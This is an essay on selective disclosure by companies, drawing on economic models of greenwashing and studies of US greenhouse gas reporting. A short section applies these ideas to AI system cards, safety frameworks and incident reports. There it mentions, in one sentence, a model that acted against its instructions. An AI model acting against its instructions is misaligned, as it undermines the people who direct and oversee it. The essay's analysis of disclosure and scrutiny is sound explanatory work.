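# Selective disclosure and how outside scrutiny constrains it: evidence from environmental reporting and AI safety reporting

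## What selective disclosure is, and why silence is not always read as bad news

Selective disclosure is when a company publishes true, favourable facts and withholds unfavourable ones, whether in an annual report, an advertisement or a technical document, so that outsiders form too good an opinion. Economists and organisation scholars have studied it closely in environmental reporting, where a company usually knows far more about its own pollution than anyone outside does. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar advantage because they test their own models for safety and have a good deal of choice over which results to publish. In both fields, companies face outside scrutiny from people they do not control, including activists, journalists, raters, auditors, researchers and regulators. Environmental reporting has a much longer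 record than AI safety reporting for judging how far this scrutiny reduces selective disclosure and how far it only changes what companies leave out.

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, give the example of Royal Caribbean, a cruise line on a list of the worst greenwashers of 2003. The company pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of its environmental progressiveness, but it had installed them on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those ships sailed in Alaska, where state law set the strictest standards in the industry. A passenger who read about the systems would picture a cleaner fleet than the company ran, and would credit the company with an improvement that Alaskan law required.

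Lyon and Maxwell define greenwashing as this kind of omission, and here too it means selective disclosure about environmental performance. In everyday use, the word also covers false and vague claims, which raise different problems. A false claim can be refuted. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, distinguishes a false claim from an incomplete one using the example of a one-ounce diamond. A seller who says it weighs two ounces is lying, while one who says it weighs at least half an ounce is telling the truth but leaving out the exact weight. A vague claim can't be tested. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, when nobody has defined "best".

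Omission seems to be more common than false claims, at least on products in shops. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2007 report by TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, on the green claims of 1,018 products in large American and Canadian stores. TerraChoice sorted the faults it found into six "sins", including separate ones for fibbing and vagueness. By far the most frequent, on 57% of the products, was the hidden trade-off. For example, a maker calls paper green because of its recycled content but leaves out the energy and water used to make it.

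A company that publishes nothing gives outsiders no flattering selection of facts that could mislead them, but they can still draw a conclusion from its silence. According to a famous argument in economics, this conclusion should be harsh enough to make almost every company disclose information.

### Unraveling

In a simple example, five companies have environmental quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own number and can prove it at no cost. Buyers pay each company what they think its quality is worth, which for a silent company is the average quality of all the silent ones. If nobody discloses, every company gets 3. The best company is worth 5, so it discloses and gains 2. The average of the silent companies then falls to 2.5, so the company of quality 4 discloses too. The same reasoning leads the companies of quality 3 and 2 to disclose, until only the worst company has nothing to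 gain from disclosing.

| Companies still silent | Price of a silent company | What the best of them gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers can identify it because it is the only one still silent. Economists call this process unraveling. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom (in *Good News and Bad News*) each proved versions of this result for a single seller, so buyers' suspicion is enough to cause unraveling even without competitors who disclose.

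The argument also applies to statements that are true but incomplete, as in selective disclosure. Grossman imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes who cannot lie about how many a box holds but can be as vague as he likes. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller knows that buyers will assume the worst quality consistent with his statement, so he might as well tell them everything. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts similarly concluded in 1986 that a single informed company will disclose in full if its audience assumes the worst whenever information is missing.

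In practice, silence is not always read as bad news. Dranove and Jin (2010) surveyed the research in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* and found that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets. Highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones keep quiet, and restaurants have not usually shown diners their hygiene reports until a regulator made them. If silence were always read as bad news, selective disclosure would mislead nobody and outside scrutiny would add little. A disclosure law would be an expensive way to get information that companies would publish anyway.

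Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result, several of them strong. One is that quality has a single, well-defined dimension, which is rarely true of pollution, since a factory can cut its water use while its carbon emissions rise. Another, which Milgrom acknowledged, is that buyers can check both the product information and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". If buyers cannot check that statement, they cannot tell a complete report from an incomplete one.

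Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a limited number of facts. If the seller has twenty facts and the buyer can absorb five, there is an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the five most favourable. The buyer knows this and assumes that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of the five. That still leaves a wide range of possibilities, which the buyer cannot narrow.

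### Three reasons why unraveling stops

To disclose, a company has to measure its performance and perhaps pay an auditor to confirm the figures, and it may give useful information to competitors. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, companies above a threshold of quality disclose and those below it stay silent. In the table, the gain from disclosing shrinks at every step. If disclosure cost 1.2, the companies of quality 5 and 4 would disclose, but the company of quality 3 would not, because it would gain only 1. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's results as showing that a higher cost raises the threshold and more precise information lowers it, because withholding precise information does a company more harm.

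A company may have an innocent reason for silence: disclosure may be costly, or the company may have no information to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business itself. One of his answers was that outsiders may not know whether a manager has the information. They then cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

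Doubling the five-company example shows the effect. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each level of quality, and only one of each pair has measured its performance. The five that have not measured must stay silent, and their average quality is 3. If the measured companies of quality 1 and 2 also stay silent, the average for the silent group falls to about 2.6. The measured company of quality 3 therefore does better by disclosing, while those of quality 1 and 2 do better by hiding. Buyers who understand this pay the right price for the silent group as a whole, but too much for the two companies that are hiding and too little for the good companies that never measured.

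Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, used the same uncertainty in a model of how interested parties release news to financial markets. This uncertainty matters even more when a company has several results to report, because it can announce its successes and say nothing about its failures, and outsiders cannot tell whether an unreported result was a failure or never existed. Lyon and Maxwell call this partial disclosure, and stress that it can mislead even people who update their beliefs correctly, leaving them with too good an opinion of the particular company that hid something.

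Real audiences may also be less sceptical than the theory requires. Suppose the buyers in the original example keep paying 3 for any silent company, whatever the other companies do. Then the companies of quality 4 and 5 disclose, those of quality 1 and 2 do not, and the company of quality 3 has no reason to. If it too stays silent, buyers are paying 3 for companies worth 2 on average. Unlike in Dye's case, the buyers are wrong about the silent companies as a group. Dranove and Jin describe several ways this can happen. People may not know that a rating exists, may not understand it, or may draw naive conclusions when it is missing. They also suggest that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average.

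It is hard to separate weak scepticism from the other explanations in a field study, because the researcher seldom knows what a silent company knew or what disclosure would have cost it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied the question in the laboratory with a simple game. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not shown. The experimenters also asked senders what they thought receivers would do, and asked receivers what information they thought senders had withheld.

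Unraveling was incomplete. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average, so the senders were not hiding bad news by mistake. Receivers also acted in line with their stated beliefs, but many were too optimistic about the information they had not seen.

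Jin and colleagues say this finding holds when receivers do not repeatedly learn what the silence concealed. Someone who buys apples learns this within the day, but a reader of environmental reports may wait years to find out, or never do so. The laboratory game shows that people can fail to punish silence even in a setting far simpler than any company report, though it does not measure how sceptical a pension fund or a government agency is.

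### What outside scrutiny can do

Scrutiny can attack these weak points in different ways, and the people who do it have different powers.

Auditors and researchers can detect what a company has left out, which reduces uncertainty about what the company knows. The possibility of detection can change the company's behaviour even before anyone finds an omission. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye modelled investors who have some chance of learning whether a company has received information. The greater that chance, the worse the news must be for the company to withhold it.

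But the checkers have their own interests. Dranove and Jin point to bond ratings, where the issuer picks the agency and pays its fee, and to car emissions inspectors, who may win business by passing cars that should fail. Even when each agency's estimates are unbiased, published ratings will be too high on average if a seller can collect several and publish only the best.

Much damaging information is already public in some form, and journalists and raters can make people notice it or present it in a way that allows comparison. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* put this kind of pressure on the car industry by setting out the problems of the Chevrolet Corvair. Publicity can also lead to legal compulsion. *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat-packing trade, helped to bring about the American Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Ratings don't help people who have never heard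 of them, and Dranove and Jin note that most consumers are unaware of hospital report cards.

Activists, customers and investors can all punish companies. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists held a mock awards ceremony for greenwashing and gave the top prize to the oil company BP for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign. Activists also try to embarrass companies in the media and organise boycotts. Punishing a company for pollution gives it a reason to hide the pollution, but punishing it for boasting selectively gives it a reason to disclose everything or say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell analyse this choice in a model of a company that activists may audit.

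Only governments can compel every company to disclose, usually in a standard format. Some rules leave the measuring to the company, as when carmakers test fuel economy and send the figures to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Under other rules, officials inspect the business, as local health boards do with restaurants. Mandatory disclosure overrides all three reasons for silence, but only for the information the rules cover. It can also backfire, as in models Dranove and Jin describe, where sellers who must disclose whatever they find decide to look for less. For example, a drug company that had to publish every study of side effects might run fewer of them.

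### What AI developers publish

The same distinctions apply to four kinds of material from AI developers. A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some of the tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A safety framework is a published document that sets out how the developer will assess severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Incident reports describe things that have gone wrong, such as a security breach or a model that acted against its instructions. Since January 2026, California has required some of this reporting under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

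Readers of a system card are in much the same position as Dye's investors. If the card reports no test result for some danger, the developer may have withheld an unfavorable result or may never have run the test. Readers can at least compare the card with other developers' cards and ask why a test is missing. Missing incident reports are difficult to spot even this way, because the developer may be the only party that knows an incident occurred.

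## A model of a company that activists may audit

In Shin's model, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding bad news or has none. Lyon and Maxwell added an activist who punishes hypocrisy rather than pollution. They had noticed that campaigners paid less attention to Exxon, for years a vocal sceptic about climate change, than to BP, which often publicised its efforts against global warming. Their model shows which companies disclose more under such pressure and which stop disclosing.

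### The set-up

A company runs two activities that affect the environment. Each is a success worth u with probability r, or a failure worth a smaller amount d with probability 1 − r. Everyone knows r, so a high r means outsiders expect the company to be clean. The outcomes become public only at a final date. Before then, the manager learns the outcome of each activity with probability θ and decides what to publish. Investors price the company at its expected value given the report, and the manager wants to maximize that price. Investors can verify whatever the manager discloses, so he can leave out an outcome but cannot invent one.

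The activist investigates whenever a company reports a success and says nothing about its other activity. If the manager is hiding a known failure, there is an overall probability α that the activist discovers it and makes the company pay a penalty P, for example through a boycott. The expected penalty is therefore αP. Lyon and Maxwell compare it with u − d, the most a company could gain by hiding a failure:

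η = αP / (u − d)

When η is 0, greenwashing costs nothing. When η is 1, the expected penalty cancels out even the largest possible gain.

The activist has to investigate before the final date. After that, everyone can see which activities failed, but not whether the manager already knew when he wrote the report.

The manager's knowledge can take six forms. The third column gives their probabilities for a company with r = 0.6 and θ = 0.5.

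| What the manager knows | Probability | Example | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | r²θ² | 0.09 | Both |
| One success only | 2rθ(1 − θ) | 0.30 | The success |
| One success and one failure | 2r(1 − r)θ² | 0.12 | Depends on η |
| Nothing | (1 − θ)² | 0.25 | Nothing |
| One failure only | 2(1 − r)θ(1 − θ) | 0.20 | Nothing |
| Two failures | (1 − r)²θ² | 0.04 | Nothing |

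The manager faces a difficult choice only when his record is mixed, with one known success and one known failure. If he knows only of successes, he reports them, and an investigation would find nothing against him. If he knows only of failures, he keeps quiet, and the activist leaves him alone because he has claimed nothing. In the example, the manager knows only of failures 24% of the time, twice as often as he has a mixed record. Increasing the penalty, by any amount, would not make him disclose those failures.

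### Full, partial and no disclosure

The arithmetic is simplest with u = 1 and d = 0. An activity is then worth its probability of success, and η equals αP. A company with a mixed record that reports both outcomes is worth 1.

The value of the other two reports depends on what investors think of an activity they have not heard about. Suppose they expect companies with mixed records to hide the failure. An activity then goes unreported either because the manager never learned the outcome, with probability 1 − θ, or because he learned that it had failed, with probability θ(1 − r). These add up to 1 − rθ. Successes account for only r(1 − θ) of that total, so investors value an unreported activity at

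q = r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ)

A company that reports only its success is worth 1 + q minus the expected penalty η, while one that reports nothing is worth 2q and faces no penalty.

With no scrutiny, partial disclosure always wins, because 1 + q is larger than both 1 and 2q. As η rises, partial disclosure loses its advantage over full disclosure when η reaches q, and its advantage over silence when η reaches 1 − q. A company that has given up partial disclosure altogether has to choose between 1 and 2q. Silence is better if q is more than one half, which is the same as

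r > 1 / (2 − θ)

Below this boundary, outsiders expect little of the company, so it gains a lot by proving a success and loses little by admitting a failure they already thought likely. Above the boundary, outsiders already expect successes, so the company gains little by proving one and loses a lot by admitting a failure.

Investors' expectations also have to be right on average, which complicates the switch. If investors expected full disclosure, they would assume that the manager did not know the outcome of an unreported activity and value it at r, which is higher than q. Hiding a failure would then bring in 1 + r − η, so companies keep disclosing fully only if η is at least r. When η lies between q and r, hiding a failure is profitable if investors expect full disclosure but not if they expect failures to be hidden, so the only stable outcome is for the company to hide the failure some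 of the time. A similar range separates partial disclosure from silence.

Lyon and Maxwell's Proposition 1 covers every combination of r, θ and η. For η between 0 and 1/2, a company with a mixed record behaves as follows.

| Range of r | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below η | Full disclosure |
| From η to η/(1 − θ + θη) | Sometimes full, sometimes partial |
| From there to (1 − η)/(1 − θη) | Partial disclosure |
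| From there to r* | Sometimes partial, sometimes silent |
| Above r* | Silence |

The last threshold, r*, is the value of r that solves

(1 − r)(1 + r²θ²) / [1 − θr(2 − (2 − r)θ)] = η

When η = 0, every company with a mixed record greenwashes. When η is between 1/2 and 1, no company always greenwashes, though some still do occasionally. When η is 1 or more, no company greenwashes, and companies disclose everything if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and nothing if r is above it.

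### Two companies under rising pressure

Take two companies with mixed records whose managers each have an even chance of learning any outcome, so θ = 0.5 and the boundary is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. One company has r = 0.6 and the other has r = 0.8.

For the company with r = 0.6, q is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Full disclosure is worth 1, partial disclosure is worth 1.43 − η, and silence is worth 0.86. The company greenwashes until η reaches 0.43, then mixes partial and full disclosure, and discloses everything once η reaches 0.6.

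For the company with r = 0.8, q is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Full disclosure is still worth 1, but partial disclosure is worth 1.67 − η and silence 1.33. This company starts to fall silent when η passes 0.33. As investors come to expect silence from companies with mixed records, the price of a silent company drops to 1.27, while a company that reported a single success would be priced at 1.8 − η. The two prices are equal at η ≈ 0.53, and above that the company always stays silent.

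| η | Company with r = 0.6 | Company with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Partial | Partial |
| 0.4 | Partial | Partial 64%, silent 36% |
| 0.5 | Partial 50%, full 50% | Partial 13%, silent 87% |
| 0.6 | Full | Silent |

Proposition 2 generalises the example. A higher expected penalty always reduces greenwashing. Lyon and Maxwell call companies below the boundary "informed browns" and those above it "uninformed greens". The higher penalty makes informed browns at least as likely as before to disclose everything, and uninformed greens at least as likely as before to disclose nothing.

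Silence can leave investors less misled than partial disclosure does, even though it withholds a true fact from the public. The company with r = 0.8 and a mixed record is worth 1. When investors expect partial disclosure and the company reports only its success, they price it at 1.67 before any penalty. When they expect silence and it says nothing, they price it at 1.27. Silence is therefore a worse outcome than partial disclosure for an activist who wants more information, but a better one for an activist who wants companies to stop looking better than they are.

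Because of the same mechanism, disclosure does not steadily rise or fall as companies get cleaner. At η = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, a company with r = 0.6 discloses 0.72 outcomes on average over all six possible records. At r = 0.7 the average falls to about 0.60, because the company now hides its mixed records, and at r = 0.8 it returns to 0.72, because the company has more pure successes to report. Lyon and Maxwell offer this as a reason why some earlier researchers found that companies with higher toxic emissions disclosed more about the environment, while others found that they disclosed less. If the model is right, neither pattern should hold everywhere, and a study that ignores activist pressure could find either.

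### Why a company may prefer not to measure

The boundary 1/(2 − θ) rises with θ, from 1/2 when managers know nothing to 1 when they know everything. Outsiders who know that a company measures its impacts carefully no longer attribute its silence to a lack of information.

Suppose the company with r = 0.8 installs a system that raises θ from 0.5 to 0.9. The boundary rises to 0.91, so the company is now below it. An unreported activity is now worth 0.29, and silence is worth 0.57. At η = 0.6, the company used to hide every mixed record completely, but now it reports both outcomes about 81% of the time and only the success the other 19%.

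According to Proposition 5, companies with mixed records get closer to full disclosure as θ approaches 1. This restores the unraveling result, but only if there is some penalty. If η is exactly zero, the company still leaves out its failure, though with θ near 1 investors are so suspicious that it gains almost nothing by doing so.

Companies often measure their impacts through an environmental management system, a set of procedures for bringing environmental questions into everyday decisions. ISO 14001 is a well-known standard for such systems. In the model a company has no reason to adopt one. Its value at the outset is 2(ru + (1 − r)d), which does not depend on θ, because investors allow for hidden failures on average. Later, a manager who has a failure to hide would rather have investors think he doesn't measure. (This calculation leaves out the penalties that the company expects to pay,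 but they are small here. With r = 0.6, θ = 0.5 and η = 0.4 they average about 0.05, against a value of 1.2.)

Real companies may still want these systems to control their operations and comply with the law. But Lyon and Maxwell cite research from 2000 by Magali Delmas, in which many American companies rejected ISO 14001 to limit public access to internal environmental information. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for governments to encourage or require such systems, even if the systems do nothing to reduce pollution, because activists' threats are more likely to make a company open about its figures when everyone knows it has them.

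### What the model leaves out

The activist in the model follows a fixed rule and does not choose targets. Lyon and Maxwell defend this assumption because there is no agreed theory of what activists want, but it affects their advice. They recommend aiming campaigns at well-informed companies with poor prospects, since these companies respond by disclosing more. If activists did so, cleaner and less informed companies would face a lower α and, according to the model, would go back to greenwashing.

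The model also takes the company's projects as given, so pressure can change what a company says about its pollution but not how much it pollutes. The model therefore cannot show whether a campaign helps the environment. It also assumes that the manager never lies, although real companies may. When the European Commission screened company websites in 2021, the authorities had reason to think that the environmental claim might be false or deceptive in 42% of cases. *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) cites this figure and models companies that can both deceive and invest.

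In the model, a company can improve its true environmental value by paying for green projects. Investors see only a rating agency's score, which the company can raise through truthful or deceptive communication. The agency gradually corrects the score towards the true value, and occasionally a public controversy suddenly exposes part of the gap between the two. Investors favour companies with high scores, which tempts companies to inflate them, but investors may also penalise a company when a controversy reveals that its score was too high.

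The penalty reduces greenwashing and increases real green investment, but unlike a large enough η in Lyon and Maxwell's model, it never determines whether greenwashing happens at all. That depends on factors such as how cheap communication is compared with real improvement and how little outsiders can see. Cartellier and colleagues also find that investors' penalty is more effective when the media are better at detecting controversies, whereas better work by rating agencies largely substitutes for the penalty.

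They also tested part of the model on monthly news data about companies around the world from December 2015 to December 2022. Average environmental communication was positive in 98.8% of months, and companies communicated more when their scores fell. Companies propping up inflated scores would behave this way, but honest companies might do the same to correct scores that were too low, and the researchers could not observe greenwashing itself.

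*Green and guilty* (Boffa, De Bortoli and Nicolodi, 2026) models companies that choose how much to invest in environmental quality and how far to exaggerate it. Consumers believe a weighted average of the claim and the truth, and more sophisticated consumers put more weight on the truth. In the model, exaggeration and real quality rise together, because both raise demand and a company that sells more earns more from any further improvement in its image.

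Warier consumers therefore reduce both real quality and exaggeration. If one company sells two unrelated products and all the cost and demand parameters are 1, real quality and exaggeration are both 0.5 when consumers are completely naive. When consumers are fully sophisticated, the exaggeration disappears, but real quality drops to 0.33.

The two models disagree because they represent scrutiny differently. In the first model, investors punish the gap between a company's reputation and its actual environmental performance, which the company can narrow by becoming cleaner. In the second, consumers stop believing exaggerated claims, so the company sells less and has less reason to improve. Boffa and colleagues suggest combining measures against greenwashing with stronger rules on environmental investment, such as minimum quality standards. They have not tested their model on data.

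### Does pressure silence companies?

Most of the evidence Lyon and Maxwell gather concerns companies that became more open under pressure. Reid and Toffel (2009) studied which companies answered the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which large investors ask companies to reveal their carbon footprints. When shareholders filed resolutions against them, companies in environmentally sensitive industries such as oil and utilities were more likely than other companies to disclose.

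Lyon and Maxwell also point to the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989. Patten found that after the spill, major oil companies, not only Exxon, doubled on average the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to closer scrutiny of the whole industry (a higher α). But the spill also made the public expect worse of oil companies (a lower r), which in the model encourages openness even if scrutiny stays the same. The amount of space also doesn't show whether the companies disclosed their failures, since they could have filled it with successes.

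Evidence on silence comes mainly from research on greenhushing, or keeping quiet about environmental efforts. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) studied companies that chose not to publicise a certification they held, and explained this as a way to avoid accusations of hypocrisy. In a summary for a general audience, Carlos warned activists and policymakers that monitoring companies might stifle the practices they want to encourage.

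Research on British service businesses, including hotels, points to similar worries. *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (Nieto-Garcia, 2025) lists businesses' fear for their reputation, lack of confidence and overreliance on certifications as reasons for silence. Lack of confidence fits the model's uninformed companies well. A manager who isn't sure what else an investigation might turn up has a reason to keep quiet that the model omits, because in the model the activist punishes only failures that the manager knew about.

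The largest of these studies, *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026), covers 1,512 listed companies from 2003 to 2022. It scores each company from 0 to 1 on internal actions, such as having a policy to cut pollution, and on external ones, such as reporting its initiatives or endorsing a global standard. As internal action increases, external action first rises and then falls, so the companies that do the most internally appear to talk less than those that do a moderate amount.

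This pattern depends on which controls the study uses. When the study sorts companies into ten bands of internal action, the fall in reporting appears only after it controls for the previous year's external score. Without that control, companies that do more also report more across all ten bands, though the increases get smaller. When the study fits a curve instead, the turning point is between 0.45 and 0.80 depending on the controls, while the average company scores 0.41 on internal action. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) cautions more generally that the measured gap between what companies disclose and how they perform depends on whose environmental ratings the researcher uses.

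*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* attributes the fall to fear of scrutiny. As evidence, it reports that companies free of public controversies score about 0.026 lower on external action than the most controversial companies with the same level of internal action. That difference is no longer statistically significant when the study compares each company only with itself over time, perhaps because controversy scores change little from year to year. The causation could also run the other way, with controversies pushing companies to say more, as the oil spill seems to have done.

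The study's formal model doesn't quite support the explanation either. In the model, more external action brings more scrutiny, which may go badly even for a well-run company but on average always improves its reputation. Such a company cuts back on external action when outsiders already think so well of it that more publicity isn't worthwhile. This is the half of Lyon and Maxwell's argument in which a success adds little, and it leaves out the hidden failure that makes boasting dangerous.

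Greenhushing seems to be common. *Sounds of silence* (Hulbert, 2026) reports research by Sonam Singh and colleagues in which up to a quarter of companies made real environmental improvements but chose not to communicate them. Companies may be avoiding other critics besides activists who hate hypocrisy. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) attributes that year's silence to defeats in court and attacks from Republican leaders, and says that most companies kept up their sustainability work but talked about it less.

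A company can satisfy Lyon and Maxwell's activist by disclosing its failures along with its successes, but fuller disclosure gives a politician who objects to the green project itself more to attack. *Greenwash And Greenhush* (Hilton, 2025) models environmental labels along these lines and explains both exaggeration and silence as results of conflicting demands from the people a company has to please.

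Most greenhushing research counts successes that companies did not advertise. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company that goes silent under pressure is also hiding a failure, so apparent modesty may be concealment. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what the company knew about its own failures, and they seldom have that information. Partial disclosure is easier to check when someone else keeps a record of the pollution, as with the American electric utilities that reported falling emissions to a voluntary registry while their actual emissions rose.

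## American greenhouse gas reporting: a voluntary registry and a mandatory one

The utilities were reporting to a registry that the US Department of Energy set up in 1994 under section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. Companies could publish their greenhouse gas emissions there, along with any reductions they had made. The department promised them recognition from customers, shareholders and officials. Some companies also hoped that if the government later limited emissions, it would give credits for cuts already made, and that an entry in the registry would support their claim.

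Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, explain that the voluntary registry's rules were deliberately loose, to attract as many companies as possible. A company could report on its whole business or a single project, and give either total emissions or emissions per unit of output. It could count savings made by its customers or carbon absorbed by trees it had planted. It could measure a reduction against a past year or against what it would otherwise have emitted. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), the past year could be any from 1987 to 1990, or an average of those years.

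A hypothetical utility has two coal plants, A and B, each generating 5 million megawatt-hours and emitting 5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. It converts part of plant A to gas, which cuts that plant's emissions to 4 million tons. To meet growing demand, it also runs plant B harder, raising emissions there to 6 million tons, and builds a small gas plant that emits another 0.5 million. The utility's total emissions rise from 10 million to 10.5 million tons, while its output rises from 10 million to 12 million megawatt-hours.

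| What the utility reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Emissions of the whole company | Rise of 0.5 million tons |
| Conversion of plant A | Cut of 1 million tons |
| Conversion of plant A, plus the gas plant compared with a coal plant it never built | Cut of 1.5 million tons |
| Emissions per megawatt-hour | Cut of 12.5% |

The registry would have accepted any of these reports. The new gas plant counts as a reduction of 0.5 million tons because a coal plant of the same size would have emitted 1 million, even if the utility never planned to build the coal plant. Lyon and Maxwell point out that companies could legally report only their successful projects.

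### What the utilities reported and what they emitted

Utilities' emissions are unusually easy to check. Utilities must report how much of each fuel they burn to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and both a company officer and an accountant must certify the figures. No utility could practically capture its carbon dioxide in those years, so researchers can calculate emissions from the carbon in the fuel. Coal with an energy content of one quadrillion British thermal units contains about 26 million metric tons of carbon. Each ton of carbon forms about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so burning that coal releases about 96 million tons. Burning natural gas with the same energy content releases about 54 million tons.

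Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared such estimates with the registry for 98 investor-owned utilities from 1995 to 2003. The participants as a group reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and the utilities that stayed out reduced theirs. An early draft, which the University of Michigan publicised in 2007, suggests that the problem went well beyond a few large companies. In 323 of the draft's 550 reports (59%), the utility's emissions had risen.

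Kim and Lyon found that joining the registry had no significant effect on a utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. They matched participants with non-participants that had seemed about equally likely to join, judging by characteristics such as revenue and political surroundings. They did this because the utilities that stayed out were much smaller and more likely to be shrinking, and a utility that sells less electricity burns less fuel even if it does nothing to become cleaner.

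Matching can't account for what researchers don't observe, such as a manager's enthusiasm for the environment. But Lyon argued in a 2011 talk, included in EPA's *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2017), that this weakness should have made the registry look more effective than it was, because an enthusiastic manager would be likely both to join and to cut emissions.

Kim and Lyon expected pressure from environmental groups to discourage selective reporting, as in the model of a company that activists may audit. They found that utilities were less likely to join the voluntary registry where these groups were strong. The 2007 draft had reported the opposite, with participants more often in states where many people belonged to environmental groups. The result therefore seems to depend on how the researchers set up the analysis. The gap between reported and actual emissions is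 much firmer evidence because it comes from directly comparing two sets of records.

### Utilities that understated their reductions

Totals for all participants hide the differences between them. In their later study, Kim and Lyon looked at 54 participating utilities separately, with 396 yearly observations from the same period. For each one they calculated

(R − A) / R

where R is the reduction the utility reported and A is the reduction it actually made. A utility that reported a cut of 100,000 tons but made one of 60,000 would score 0.4. If it had actually cut 140,000 tons it would score −0.4, and if its emissions had risen by 50,000 tons it would score 1.5.

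Many scores were close to zero, but others were well above or below it. Kim and Lyon call understating emission reductions "brownwashing". A company might do this because shareholders suspect that environmental projects waste money. Kim and Lyon cite two studies in which share prices fell by about 1% after companies announced voluntary emission cuts.

Growing utilities were more likely to exaggerate. A utility that wants to build or expand a plant needs permits, and regulators tend to be more lenient with companies that have taken part in voluntary environmental programmes. Utilities in states that had opened their electricity markets to competition were more likely to understate. In a regulated market, officials allow a utility to earn a fair return on its investments, but under competition its shareholders carry more of the risk and watch its spending more closely. Utilities in competitive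 markets were even more likely to understate when their profits were low.

Some of these patterns could arise even if what managers wanted to say never changed. If the invented utility files the same report on plant A every year while demand keeps growing, both its actual emissions and its score rise. A shrinking utility emits less because it sells less, and it has no project to report. Kim and Lyon controlled for yearly changes in emissions, which should remove part of this effect, but they could not observe why a manager left something out.

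Outside scrutiny seemed to reduce both exaggeration and understatement. Growth had about a third as much effect on exaggeration in a state with average Sierra Club membership as it would in a state with no members. Its effect was similarly weaker in states where politicians had higher scores for their environmental voting records or where enforcement against polluters was more frequent. Scrutiny also weakened the link between low profits and understatement, but by less, and the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

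The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Kim and Lyon give the median gap between reported and actual reductions as 5.5%, which would make the typical report almost accurate. That is hard to reconcile with the 2007 draft, in which most reports claimed a cut when the utility's emissions had risen. In every such case, the gap is more than 100%.

In 2006 the Department of Energy revised the registry to require company-wide reporting. The department explained that most large companies regularly do things that happen to reduce emissions, so they always have a project to report, but nobody can judge its importance without knowing the company's total emissions. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents the utilities, accepted that the rules for earning credits might need to be stricter but opposed tying credits to company-wide reports. The registry closed in 2011 after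 budget cuts.

### Mandatory reporting

By then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was running a mandatory programme, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Since 2010 it has required large facilities to report their emissions each year, and the EPA publishes the figures. J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) gives the threshold as 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or the equivalent in other gases. Suppliers of fuels and industrial gases above a similar threshold must also report.

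The hypothetical utility would have to report 4 million tons for plant A, 6 million for plant B and 0.5 million for the gas plant. It could still advertise the conversion of plant A, but anyone could add up the three figures and see that the utility's total had risen.

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied power plants, so their work is the closest comparison with the research on the voluntary registry. They estimated that plants covered by the programme cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7%, with a larger effect at plants owned by publicly traded companies. Specialists could already calculate utilities' emissions from fuel records, as Kim and Lyon did, so if the estimate is right, putting the figures in one accessible place may have mattered more than revealing anything new.

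Comparing plants covered by the programme with exempt ones controls for anything that affected both groups equally, but not for a company moving its dirtier generation to exempt plants, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. Yang and colleagues found signs that some owners behaved strategically.

In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) found that industrial facilities reduced their emissions by 7.9% after the figures became public. In an earlier draft, Tomar (2022) said he focused on facilities whose emissions outsiders mostly could not find elsewhere. Publication provided much more new information about these facilities than about power plants.

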